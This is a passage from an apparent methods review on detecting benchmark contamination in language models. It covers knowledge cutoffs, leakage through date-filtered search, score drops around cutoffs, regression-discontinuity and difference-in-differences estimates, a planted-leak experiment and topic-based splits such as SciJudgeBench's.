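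LLMLagBench's questions stop in October 2025, so it cannot yet find where the newest models' knowledge ends. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in its current line-up, including Claude Fable 5.2. A cutoff estimated from news questions may also be wrong for other material, such as research papers, if the developer collected the two at different times.

### How later information gets past a correct cutoff

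A model with no later text in its training data may still receive later information during the test, most obviously through live search, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) lists edited pages, boxes of related links and unreliable dates among the ways later information gets past the filter. In a case from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the search limit was 27 April 2025, but one result, an August 2024 page about the conflict in Ethiopia, contained a link to a situation update dated 30 April 2025.

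The ranking of search results can also reveal information from after the search's date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Even if every page in such a list were correctly dated, the order would still reflect what people cared about later.

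A model may receive recent information without the tester knowing. A chat application may search the web in the background, or its operator may put recent facts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Researchers can reduce this risk by using the developer interface with their own instructions and all tools switched off. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is not a substitute, because its forecasts can still benefit from that knowledge (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026).

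A model's name can also stay the same when the version changes. Most companies keep a dated version fixed after release, but a general name such as "latest" may point to a new model a month later. Testers should therefore record the exact version and the day of the run. Otherwise they may compare the dates of their test data with the cutoff of a model they did not use.

People may know an outcome before its official date. A paper's two-year citation count becomes final on its second anniversary, but most of the citations are already there after 22 months. If a model's cutoff falls in the last two months, its training data could include a nearly complete count. The safe date for such an item is the first day a well-informed person could have been fairly sure of the outcome.

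The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecasting dataset of questions resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the question's presence in the dataset shows that the answer is "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

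### Choosing a safe boundary

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model can predict which of two methods performed better, using results that first became public in a paper. The dates and scores in this example are invented. The model came out on 16 March 2026. Its developer lists March 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff, June 2025 as the training cutoff, and September 2025 as the end of the fine-tuning data. The model's score on dated news questions starts to fall for events in April 2025 and reaches its lowest level for events after August.

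The team starts from the latest plausible cutoff, 30 September 2025. The earlier dates show only where the model's knowledge becomes thin, and it may also have been trained on later papers. The team then adds a margin for undocumented data and for papers that circulated before their recorded date. Paleka and colleagues recommend a margin of a few months. Three months would have covered GPT-5's correct answers about October and November 2024. Wen and colleagues left no margin when they split their data at GPT-4.1's stated cutoff. With three months added, the test set starts on 1 January 2026.

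The release date limits how large the margin needs to be:

boundary = the earlier of (latest plausible cutoff + margin) and (release date)

If the developer gives no knowledge cutoff, as with Mistral Large 2512, the release date is the safest substitute. Benchmark builders don't always use it because it often leaves fewer test items.

The team then moves the boundary and repeats the analysis on 1,000 pairs from July 2025 onwards, sorted by the day the results first became public.

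| Results first public | Pairs | Accuracy in this period | Accuracy from this period onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 200 | 90% | 74% |
| October to December 2025 | 200 | 82% | 70% |
| 1 January to 15 March 2026 | 200 | 68% | 66% |
| From 16 March 2026 | 400 | 65% | 65% |

Splitting at the stated training cutoff would have given an accuracy of 74%. The chosen boundary gives 66%, and moving it to the release date gives 65%, a difference well within the margin of error of about five points for 400 pairs. The team can therefore report both figures, with 66% as the main result. It should also publish the accuracy for each period, because moving the boundary by three months keeps most of the same pairs, so much of the change is not visible in the last column.

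The high score for October to December could mean that the model had seen those papers, or that the pairs were easier. Leaving out those months is safe either way, so the team can choose a boundary without knowing which explanation is right. If accuracy had kept falling among papers published after the model's release, a larger margin would not have helped, because training was already over. The team would have had to look for another cause, such as harder pairs.

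## What a score drop after the cutoff does and does not show

When a model scores much worse on benchmark items from after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, researchers usually infer that it saw the earlier items in training. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of how well language models write code in four programming languages, applies this reasoning to GPT-4o. The model solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of those from after it, and its score in Scala fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its accuracy was low throughout and hardly changed. The paper treats the two falls as a sign of possible contamination. That may be right, but the low scores in OCaml and Haskell had less room to fall, and the later tasks may have been harder.

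The comparison is still a routine check for new benchmarks. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes one for its 322 programming problems. But a model may show no drop even though it trained on the earlier items, or a clear drop even though it never saw them.

### Early evidence from programming problems

In March 2023, Horace He reported testing GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021, on about 8,000 Codeforces problems.

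*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), the preprint version of the study, also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough guide to how many copies the training data might contain. A model that relies on memory should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before its cutoff. GPT-4 fitted this pattern. On problems from before the cutoff, its odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count, after allowing for difficulty. On later problems, the estimated change was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo were less clear, with estimated increases of 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, and overlapping intervals.

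A break in the link between how widely a problem was copied and whether GPT-4 solved it is better evidence of memorisation than a score drop alone. Harder problems after 2021 would lower GPT-4's scores, but they would not obviously break that link. However, the typical example input given with a problem grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference could have affected the results. They also tested for memorisation more directly by giving the models a problem's number and asking for its title, but the models did no better on widely copied problems.

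The study's other source was Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final number without running any code. They solved some of the 765 older puzzles and none of the 72 newer ones. Here the successes before the cutoff are stronger evidence of memorisation than the failures after it. Roberts and colleagues are fairly sure that memorisation occurred, because the models got any of these puzzles right at all.

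*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) built the comparison into a benchmark. It labelled 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 with their contest dates, so that users could score a model only on problems newer than its cutoff. A base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's LeetCode score fell for problems from November 2023 onwards, which matched its stated cutoff.

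Two other results make memorisation the likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff came before all the problems, showed no comparable fall, so the later LeetCode problems were probably not much harder. All the models also scored about the same each month on AtCoder, except possibly in the first two months, whereas a general loss of up-to-date knowledge should have lowered scores there too. LeetCode supplied fewer than 20 problems a month, so the monthly scores are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 60% to nearly zero.

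### Contamination without a drop

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in research papers and did not find it. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that have one definite answer and need more than five reasoning steps. Another model removed trivial and repeated questions, and human checkers then rejected 47 of the 1,690 that were left. The remaining 1,643 questions came from 1,098 papers, with roughly equal numbers from each month.

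Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered the questions. If memorising the older papers had helped the models, their accuracy should have fallen on papers published after their cutoffs. It rose in 14 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Cutoff | Change in mathematics | Change in physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
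| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |

The mean change was +2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 changes as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions. Most of the rise came from physics, where the mean change was +3.6 points, compared with +0.8 in mathematics.

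Zhang and colleagues cannot fully explain the rise. They suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier. This could also hide contamination. If a model gained three points from memory on the older questions, and the newer questions were five points easier, its score would still rise by two points after the cutoff.

They then tested whether the form of the question mattered by removing words from the abstracts of the same papers and asking models to fill in the blanks. For a paper about the symplectic Schur process, the model had to supply the word "symplectic", whereas the generated question about that paper asks for the limit of a determinant. On fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

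These drops are weak evidence. Each model filled in about 2,000 blanks, five per paper. If half of them fell on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error for the difference would be more than four points. Three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from RealMath, an earlier benchmark built from mathematics papers.

Rewriting questions also often reduced or removed the drop. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems with new names, settings and test values but the same underlying algorithm. For example, a problem about an array of numbers might become one about a list of weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems. The effect was less consistent on multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. Rewording reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop from 2.65 to 0.62 points and turned GPT-4's drop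 of 1.04 points into a rise of 2.81. But GPT-4o mini still dropped by 4.99 points, compared with 7.59 on the original wording.

The final experiment used OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers that were definitely in those data and wrote one question of each kind about every paper. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much more likely a model would be to give a certain answer if one training document had counted slightly more:

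influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log-probability)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ (gradient of the document's loss)

The gradients show how the answer's probability and the document's loss respond to small changes in the model's weights. Influence is high when training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The matrix G adjusts for how sensitive the model is to different weight changes, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

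Among 10,000 sampled training documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. It ranked first for 17.5% of the generated questions and in the top three for a quarter of them. This fits the idea that a generated question does little to bring back a memorised paper. However, a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so its gradients may resemble the paper's because the wording is the same. The experiment also had no questions from after OLMo 2's cutoff, so it cannot show directly why the drop disappears.

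A score that stays flat across the cutoff does not show that the papers were absent from the training data, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does. It also does not show whether the score is inflated. The model may have trained on the papers, but if the new questions differ so much from them that memory doesn't help, the score may still be a fair measure of reasoning. The earlier score may also be inflated without a later drop, if the later questions happen to be easier.

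### A drop without contamination

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran the check on questions where it should have found no memorisation. They used 1,646 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each of five models, they kept only the questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. They then split these questions at the median date and compared the two halves, as an auditor would compare questions from before and after a cutoff.

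Each question also had a crowd forecast from before the outcome was known, which served as a guide to its difficulty. With an outcome of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score was

score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A positive score in the formula means the model beat the crowd.

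GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have concluded that all four had seen answers in training. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, but its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models on questions from that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant.

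They attribute the original gaps to a recency effect, meaning that the models knew more about the background to events closer to their cutoffs. The mix of questions may also have changed in ways the crowd forecast missed, since it is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Neither explanation involves memorised answers.

The result relies on the stated cutoffs being accurate, and GPT-5 correctly answered some news questions from the two months after its stated cutoff. The comparison on shared questions would detect training data that ran into spring 2026, but not a 2024 cutoff that was wrong by two months. Even so, leaked outcomes could explain the whole result only if all four stated cutoffs were more than a month too early.

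### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores, outcomes and dates cannot reveal how much contamination has inflated a result. They write the model's error as

observed error = honest error − error saved by leaked information

The honest error is the error the model would have made using only information it could legitimately have. After the cutoff nothing has leaked, so the observed error equals the honest error. Before the cutoff, researchers can observe only the honest error minus the reduction due to the leak. An average observed error of 0.15 could come from an honest error of 0.15 with no leak, or from an honest error of 0.20 and a leak that lowered it by 0.05. Collecting more questions makes the estimate of the observed error more precise but doesn't help separate the honest error from the effect of the leak.

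The theorem assumes only that leaked information does not make the model worse on average and that there is none after the cutoff. The honest error can vary with time in any way. The largest possible error is 1, so the inflation in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of that range is unrealistic, since always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. But even if the honest error could not exceed 0.25, the inflation could be as high as 0.10, which is larger than any of the gaps in the clean test.

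### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Researchers therefore need outside information about how the model would have done without the leak. If they know the cutoff date, they can use regression discontinuity, a method for estimating the effects of thresholds. The model's knowledge apart from memorised outcomes should fade gradually, but it cannot have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff. If its error jumps at exactly that date, the size of the jump estimates how much memorisation inflated its score on questions from just before the cutoff.

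The score drop at the cutoff measures memorisation only if the cutoff date is right and nothing else, such as the source of the questions, changes at the same time. The drop can also understate memorisation. Training data thin out before a cutoff, so the model may have memorised few of the outcomes closest to it. Some outcomes just after the cutoff were also nearly certain beforehand, such as an election with a clear leader in the polls. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, so to correct scores on questions from two years earlier, researchers would have to assume how performance without memorisation changed over those two years.

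Difference-in-differences uses a clean control model. Researchers measure how much both models' scores fall between the two periods and subtract the control's fall from the target's. Suppose two models answer the same questions, with these invented results:

| Model | Before the target's cutoff | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Clean control | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

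The control cannot have seen any of the answers, so its fall of 4 points must come from harder questions, fading knowledge or chance. If the target would have fallen by the same amount without contamination, the rest of its fall is inflation:

estimated inflation = (62 − 54) − (50 − 46) = 4 points

adjusted earlier score = 62 − 4 = 58%

The control can be weaker than the target, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between them. But without contamination, the two models' scores must change with question date in the same way. A much weaker model might score 20% in both periods because it can solve only the easiest questions, which are equally easy in both. Using it as the control would attribute all 8 points to contamination. A control whose knowledge fades faster than the target's would hide real inflation.

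The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of points or the same proportion of the earlier score. The control lost 8% of its earlier score. If the target would have lost the same proportion, its uninflated earlier score was 58.7% and the inflation was 3.3 points. Chance affects the estimate more than this choice does. With 400 questions in each period and independent errors, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, and reducing it to 4 points would take about 2,400 questions per period. Scoring both models on the same questions reduces the margin if they tend to fail on the same ones.

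Researchers can partly check the main assumption, that the two models' scores would otherwise change at the same rate, by comparing the models over a period that is clean for both. If the rates differ in that period, they probably differed earlier too. Finding a suitable control model is often harder. An older model is clean but may be much weaker, which is one reason to train models only on data up to a fixed date.

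### How much a leaked answer is worth

Contamination does not inflate every question by the same amount. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as something that moves the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast h towards the outcome Y. The weight w is 0 if the model used no leaked information and 1 if it fully recalled the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives

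forecast − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y)

If b0 is the honest squared error, (h − Y)², then the squared error with the leak is (1 − w)²b0. The inflation is the difference between the two:

b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w)

A model that moves halfway to the right answer (w = 0.5) gets w(2 − w) = 75% of the benefit of full recall. If its forecast without recall was 40% and the event happened, its squared error was 0.6² = 0.36. Moving halfway raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.3² = 0.09, a 75% reduction. Even at w = 0.3, the model gets 51% of the full benefit. Squared error penalises large mistakes disproportionately, so the first part of the correction reduces it most.

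The formula also implies that the best place to look for contamination is among outcomes that the training data covered well and that the model would otherwise have given a low probability, because scores are inflated most there. If the model would have forecast 90% without recall and the event happened, b0 is only 0.01, so even full recall can lower it by only 0.01. An average contamination rate for the whole benchmark doesn't show this difference.

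The 75% figure applies only to squared error. If a model recalls the solution to a programming problem with probability w, and otherwise solves it without recall with probability p0, recall raises its success rate by w(1 − p0), so half the recall gives half the benefit. The formula for forecasts also assumes that leaked information always moves the model towards the truth, but a misleading early news report could move it away.

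### A test with a planted leak

To check these methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model. They trained both on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, plus news-style documents about forecasting questions that had been settled before a mock cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's had the outcomes removed, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only one was given the answers. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

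The copy with the answers had no advantage on questions without documents. Its squared error was lower by about 0.01 on questions with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. Accuracy rose similarly with the number of copies of each test question in the Hubble models, whose developers planted the questions in the pretraining data.

The inflation was also largest where the formula predicts. With 64 documents, it was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth. The researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, and the formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups they compared. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

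Zhang and Stadie then analysed the models as an outsider would, using only the dates and scores. The copy with the answers had a jump of 0.052 at the mock cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy and −0.014 at a date with no cutoff. The method located the leak correctly, but the jump was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024.

Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the planted documents were "no", which made the model more likely to answer "no" to everything. This raised its error only slightly on the earlier questions, where few outcomes were "yes", but by 0.028 on the later ones, where more than a third were "yes". A jump can therefore combine inflated earlier scores with worsened later ones, so subtracting all of it from the earlier score may overcorrect. This bias is probably stronger with documents about one narrow set of questions than with ordinary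 web data.

### Jumps in released models

Zhang and Stadie next applied the method to a larger version of LiveCodeBench, with 1,055 problems. They compared each model tested with others whose 2025 cutoffs came after the problems. Those comparison models may have been trained on problems from both sides of the tested model's cutoff, but that date has no bearing on their training, so any change in their scores there should reflect difficulty. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points more than theirs at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested.

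The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o. Its jump stayed at 8.9 points after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, whereas Claude's shrank to 7.9 and fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o was also one of the models whose drop disappeared when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problems. Together, these results make it likely that GPT-4o had memorised particular problems or solutions.

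These results still don't give a corrected score for all the earlier problems. An older version of GPT-4 had seen none of them, and using it as the control gave an estimated inflation of 14.5 to 16.8 points. But its performance over time was too different from GPT-4o's for the comparison to be reliable. Extending the later trend backwards gave estimates from −10.5 to +17.2 points for the same version of GPT-4o, depending on the curve and period chosen.

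The method can also fail more visibly. GPT-5 had a jump of −11.9 points at its cutoff because the control models improved more than it did on later problems. Contamination would not normally produce a negative jump this large, so the assumption that the models would change in the same way without contamination was probably wrong.

On the forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two control models that had January 2026 cutoffs. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. GPT-5.5's estimated jump was +0.034, but the control models could have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide part of any leak.

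For GPT-5.5, Zhang and Stadie therefore used a cleaner reference, the forecasts that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. Compared with these, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Similar tests at dates with no cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048, some of them statistically significant, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. Zhang and Stadie call the result "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". The planted-leak test also gives reason to doubt that 0.078 measures how much memorisation raised GPT-5.5's earlier scores.

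### What the null results leave open

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. For each such result, Zhang and Stadie give the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. This minimum ranges from 0.053 to 0.111 for the four models tested at their own cutoffs. The planted leak produced a jump of 0.052, so a similar leak in any of these models could easily have gone unnoticed.

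They also used difference-in-differences on five models whose scores were higher on questions from before July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. None of the adjusted estimates was significantly positive, but the smallest detectable effects were again between 0.046 and 0.098. Two estimates were significantly negative, which suggests that subtracting GPT-5's change removed too much. The estimate for the main target, a version of Qwen3.5, rose from 0.020 to 0.055 when the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-5 as the control.

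Qwen3.5 has another problem that a larger test would not solve. Its developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memorisation raised its scores equally in both periods, the comparison would show no inflation. Moving the boundary by up to six months in either direction does not help, because every date tested may still fall within the period covered by the training data.

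## Splitting by research topic or field

A topic split needs no training cutoff. It tests whether what a model learned in fine-tuning also works in other fields. For example, a model fine-tuned on computer science papers may learn that papers tend to get more citations when their abstracts mention a public code release. This cue still helps the model on later computer science papers, but not on pure mathematics papers, which seldom come with code.

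A topic split, like any split of the fine-tuning data, does not rule out exposure during pretraining, and fine-tuning can even make that exposure more useful. A model may learn from computer science pairs that recalling how often people mention a paper is a good way to pick the winner. It can then do the same with well-known physics papers from its pretraining data, and its physics score will rise without any fine-tuning on physics.

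### Choosing what to hold out

The simplest method uses existing labels. The preprint server arXiv lists each paper under a primary category, such as computer vision or number theory, so a benchmark builder can train on some categories and test on others. These labels are free and anyone can check them, but they depend on how people choose to file their papers. One group may file a machine learning paper under computer science while another files a very similar paper under statistics.

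A builder can instead group papers by their text. A program turns each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. It then groups nearby vectors into clusters, and the builder puts each cluster on one side of the split. This groups related papers even when their labels differ. But the clusters depend on the program and its settings, and a paper at the edge of one cluster may closely resemble a paper in the next.

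Holding out a whole field, such as physics, usually makes the two sides of the split less alike. It also changes many things at once, including vocabulary, writing conventions, citation habits and how much the model already knew about the field. If the score falls, it is hard to tell which change caused it.

### Topic leakage

In authorship verification, a program decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Researchers want it to recognise writing style instead of subject matter, so they test it on topics that were absent from its training. However, test topics can share information with training topics even when their labels differ. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) calls this topic leakage.

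Sawatphol and colleagues used fan fiction, amateur stories set in existing fictional worlds, and treated each world (or "fandom") as a topic. The full collection has about 4,000 fandoms. When they drew 70 at random and split them, *X-Men: Evolution* could end up in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set. The vectors for these two fandoms had a cosine similarity of 0.971, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* were also split between the two sets, as were *Batman* and *DC Superheroes*.

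To reduce the overlap, they select topics that are unlike one another. They average the vectors of all the stories in each fandom and start with the fandom least similar to the rest. At each step they compute, for every remaining fandom,

leakage score = (mean similarity to the chosen fandoms) × (highest similarity to any one of them)

and add the fandom with the lowest score. The second factor keeps out a fandom that has a near-twin among those already chosen but resembles none of the others. After 70 fandoms they stop and discard the rest. The most similar pair across the split then had a similarity of 0.872.

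They checked the effect with a program designed to rely on topic. It ignores the most frequent words, such as "the" and "are", and compares mainly the remaining content words. Its overall score fell from 0.874 on the random selections to 0.852 on the dissimilar one, while a program that compares short sequences of letters scored almost the same on both (0.927 and 0.926). Topic leakage would produce this pattern, but the effect is small. The first program still scored 0.852 on the dissimilar selection, so either plenty of shared topic information remained or an author's choice of content words is itself a mark of style.

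The selection also made the ranking of the five programs tested more consistent across splits, raising the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.92, but it discards most of the topics. Merging similar topics, so that both X-Men fandoms stay on the same side of the split, keeps more data, and the rankings in the tests were only slightly less stable.

### Separating the topic from the amount of data

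A score on unseen topics means little without a comparison score on familiar ones, and the two models or test sets should differ only in topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) made such a comparison with a program trained to identify who wrote Reddit posts. It used 2,669 people who had each written in at least ten subreddits, the site's topic forums. In the topic split, each person's test posts came from subreddits where the program had not seen that person write. The other split was random, with the same number of training and test posts for each person. The right person was among the program's eight best guesses 75.1% of the time with the random split and 68.4% with the topic split. The 6.7-point difference estimates how much changing topic lowers accuracy, and it may be an underestimate if the subreddits overlap as the fandoms did.

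Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) show in *When Writing Style Drifts* that the amount of training data matters in its own right, using texts from a German fan fiction site. They trained authorship verification models on stories, reviews or forum posts and tested each model on all three. A fine-tuned language model reached an F1 of 0.89 on reviews when trained on reviews, and about 0.2 less when trained on stories or forum posts. But the stories were about seven times as long as the reviews, and the training sets differed in size.

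Kiefer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with texts of 500 words and equally small datasets. Reviews were still the easiest to verify, at 0.84, with stories and forum posts both at 0.74. The score for reviews fell from 0.89 even though they were longer, which should have helped, so the drop probably came from less training data. Training on the same kind of text isn't always best. In the original experiment, models trained on reviews or stories did better on forum posts than a model trained on forum posts.

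### How SciJudgeBench pairs its papers

SciJudgeBench, the citation benchmark by Tong and colleagues, has both a date split and a topic split for the same task. Each of its 720,341 training pairs, all from up to 2024, matches two papers by arXiv subcategory and approximate date. If H is the higher citation count and L the lower one, a training pair must satisfy

H − L ≥ 8  and  (H − L) / H ≥ 0.3

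A pair with 30 and 21 citations just qualifies for training. The main test set has 1,000 pairs from the same subcategories and periods, but the gap must be at least 32 citations and 50%, so the right answers are clearer than in training. None of the test papers appear in the training data.

For the 904 pairs from 2025, Tong and colleagues matched papers by month and subcategory and used citation counts from 22 July 2026. They kept the minimum gap of 32 citations for computer science and physics but lowered it to 12 for mathematics and the remaining fields, which had too few pairs with larger gaps.

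They fine-tuned eight open models, which they call judges, by reinforcement learning. Each judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, chooses one, and receives a reward if the choice is correct.

### Why weak models score below chance

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore show each pair twice, with the order reversed, and count it as correct only if the model picks the more cited paper both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% and always picking the first paper scores 0%, whereas both would score 50% under ordinary scoring.

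Before training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3%. This is far below guessing, so on most pairs it must have chosen by position or failed to give a usable answer. After training it scored 61.9%, a gain of 56.6 points, but much of that gain may have nothing to do with judging papers. If a model gets a share s of the pairs right in both orders, its ordinary accuracy must lie

between s and (1 + s)/2

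because each of the other pairs can add at most one correct answer out of two. The model's ordinary accuracy was therefore at most 52.7% before training and at least 61.9% after it. The improvement could be as small as 9 points.

The rule also exaggerates transfer between fields. A model that learns from computer science pairs to ignore the order of the papers will score higher in mathematics without knowing any more about what makes a mathematics paper influential. The problem is less serious for models that score well before training. The larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 69.7% before training, so it must have chosen consistently on most pairs. Some of its 13-point gain could still come from greater consistency, and reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the stricter score would show how much.

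### The judges on later papers

The 30B judge scored 82.7% on the main test set and 83.1% on the 2025 pairs. The untrained model's score rose more than the judge's on the 2025 pairs, so the gain from training fell from 13.0 to 11.4 points.

The underlying model came out on 30 July 2025, so it could have trained on papers from the first half of that year. Tong and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs from before and after the release, leaving out August. The judge scored 83.4% on 638 pairs from January to July and 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December. The margin of error on the later group is more than 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Training the judge raised its accuracy on the later pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, and those papers cannot have been in the underlying model's pretraining data.

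Judges based on the older Qwen2.5 models were less stable. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all lost between 7 and 8 points on the 2025 pairs, while the same models without fine-tuning lost 2 to 4. Every 2025 paper appeared after these models' release in September 2024. Their training data may have covered too little about the topics that became popular in 2025 (a recency effect), or they may have memorised how people received the older papers, which would have inflated their scores on the main test set. Both model families were fine-tuned on the same pairs, so a date split of the fine-tuning data cannot explain the difference in stability.

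### The judges in other fields

For the topic split, Tong and colleagues trained judges on computer science pairs alone and tested them on every field. The 30B judge still improved in mathematics and physics, but by much less than the judge trained on all fields:

| Field | Training pairs available | Test pairs | Before training | Trained on all fields | Trained on computer science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
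| Mathematics | 32,182 | 204 | 79.9% | 89.7% (+9.8) | 83.3% (+3.4) |
| Physics | 598,426 | 340 | 64.4% | 81.2% (+16.8) | 70.9% (+6.5) |

Roughly a third of the gain remained in each field. The other two thirds can't all be attributed to field-specific knowledge or cues, because the judge was also trained on less data. Tong and colleagues made the computer science training set by filtering the full one, which left 75,530 of 720,341 pairs, or about a tenth. Their settings call for a single pass through the training pairs, so the judge also had about a tenth as many updates. They found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. A judge trained on 75,530 pairs from all fields would therefore also have scored lower than one trained on the full set.

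Both kinds of judge had trained on computer science, so their scores in that field help to gauge this. In an earlier version of the study, which used a smaller test set, five Qwen2.5 judges and one Llama judge were less accurate when trained on computer science alone than when trained on all fields. Their accuracy was lower by an average of 1.5 points in mathematics, 3.6 in physics and 4.6 in the remaining fields. It was also 3.2 points lower in computer science. A change of field can't explain the drop in computer science, so having less training data probably caused a good part of the drops in the other fields.

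Chance could also explain the result in mathematics, where the 30B judge's gain fell from 20 pairs to 7, because the difference between the two judges is about as large as the margin of error. In the earlier version, training the same model on computer science alone made it 6.6 points worse at mathematics. The loss in physics is harder to attribute to chance, but physics supplied 83% of the full training set, so dropping it removed far more data than dropping mathematics did.

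A fair comparison would train a second judge on 75,530 pairs drawn at random from all fields. The difference between its scores and the computer science judge's would measure the effect of leaving out the other fields. The current scores show that some of the improvement carries over to fields outside the fine-tuning data, but they don't show how much of the rest was specific to a field.

### Leakage between SciJudgeBench's own fields

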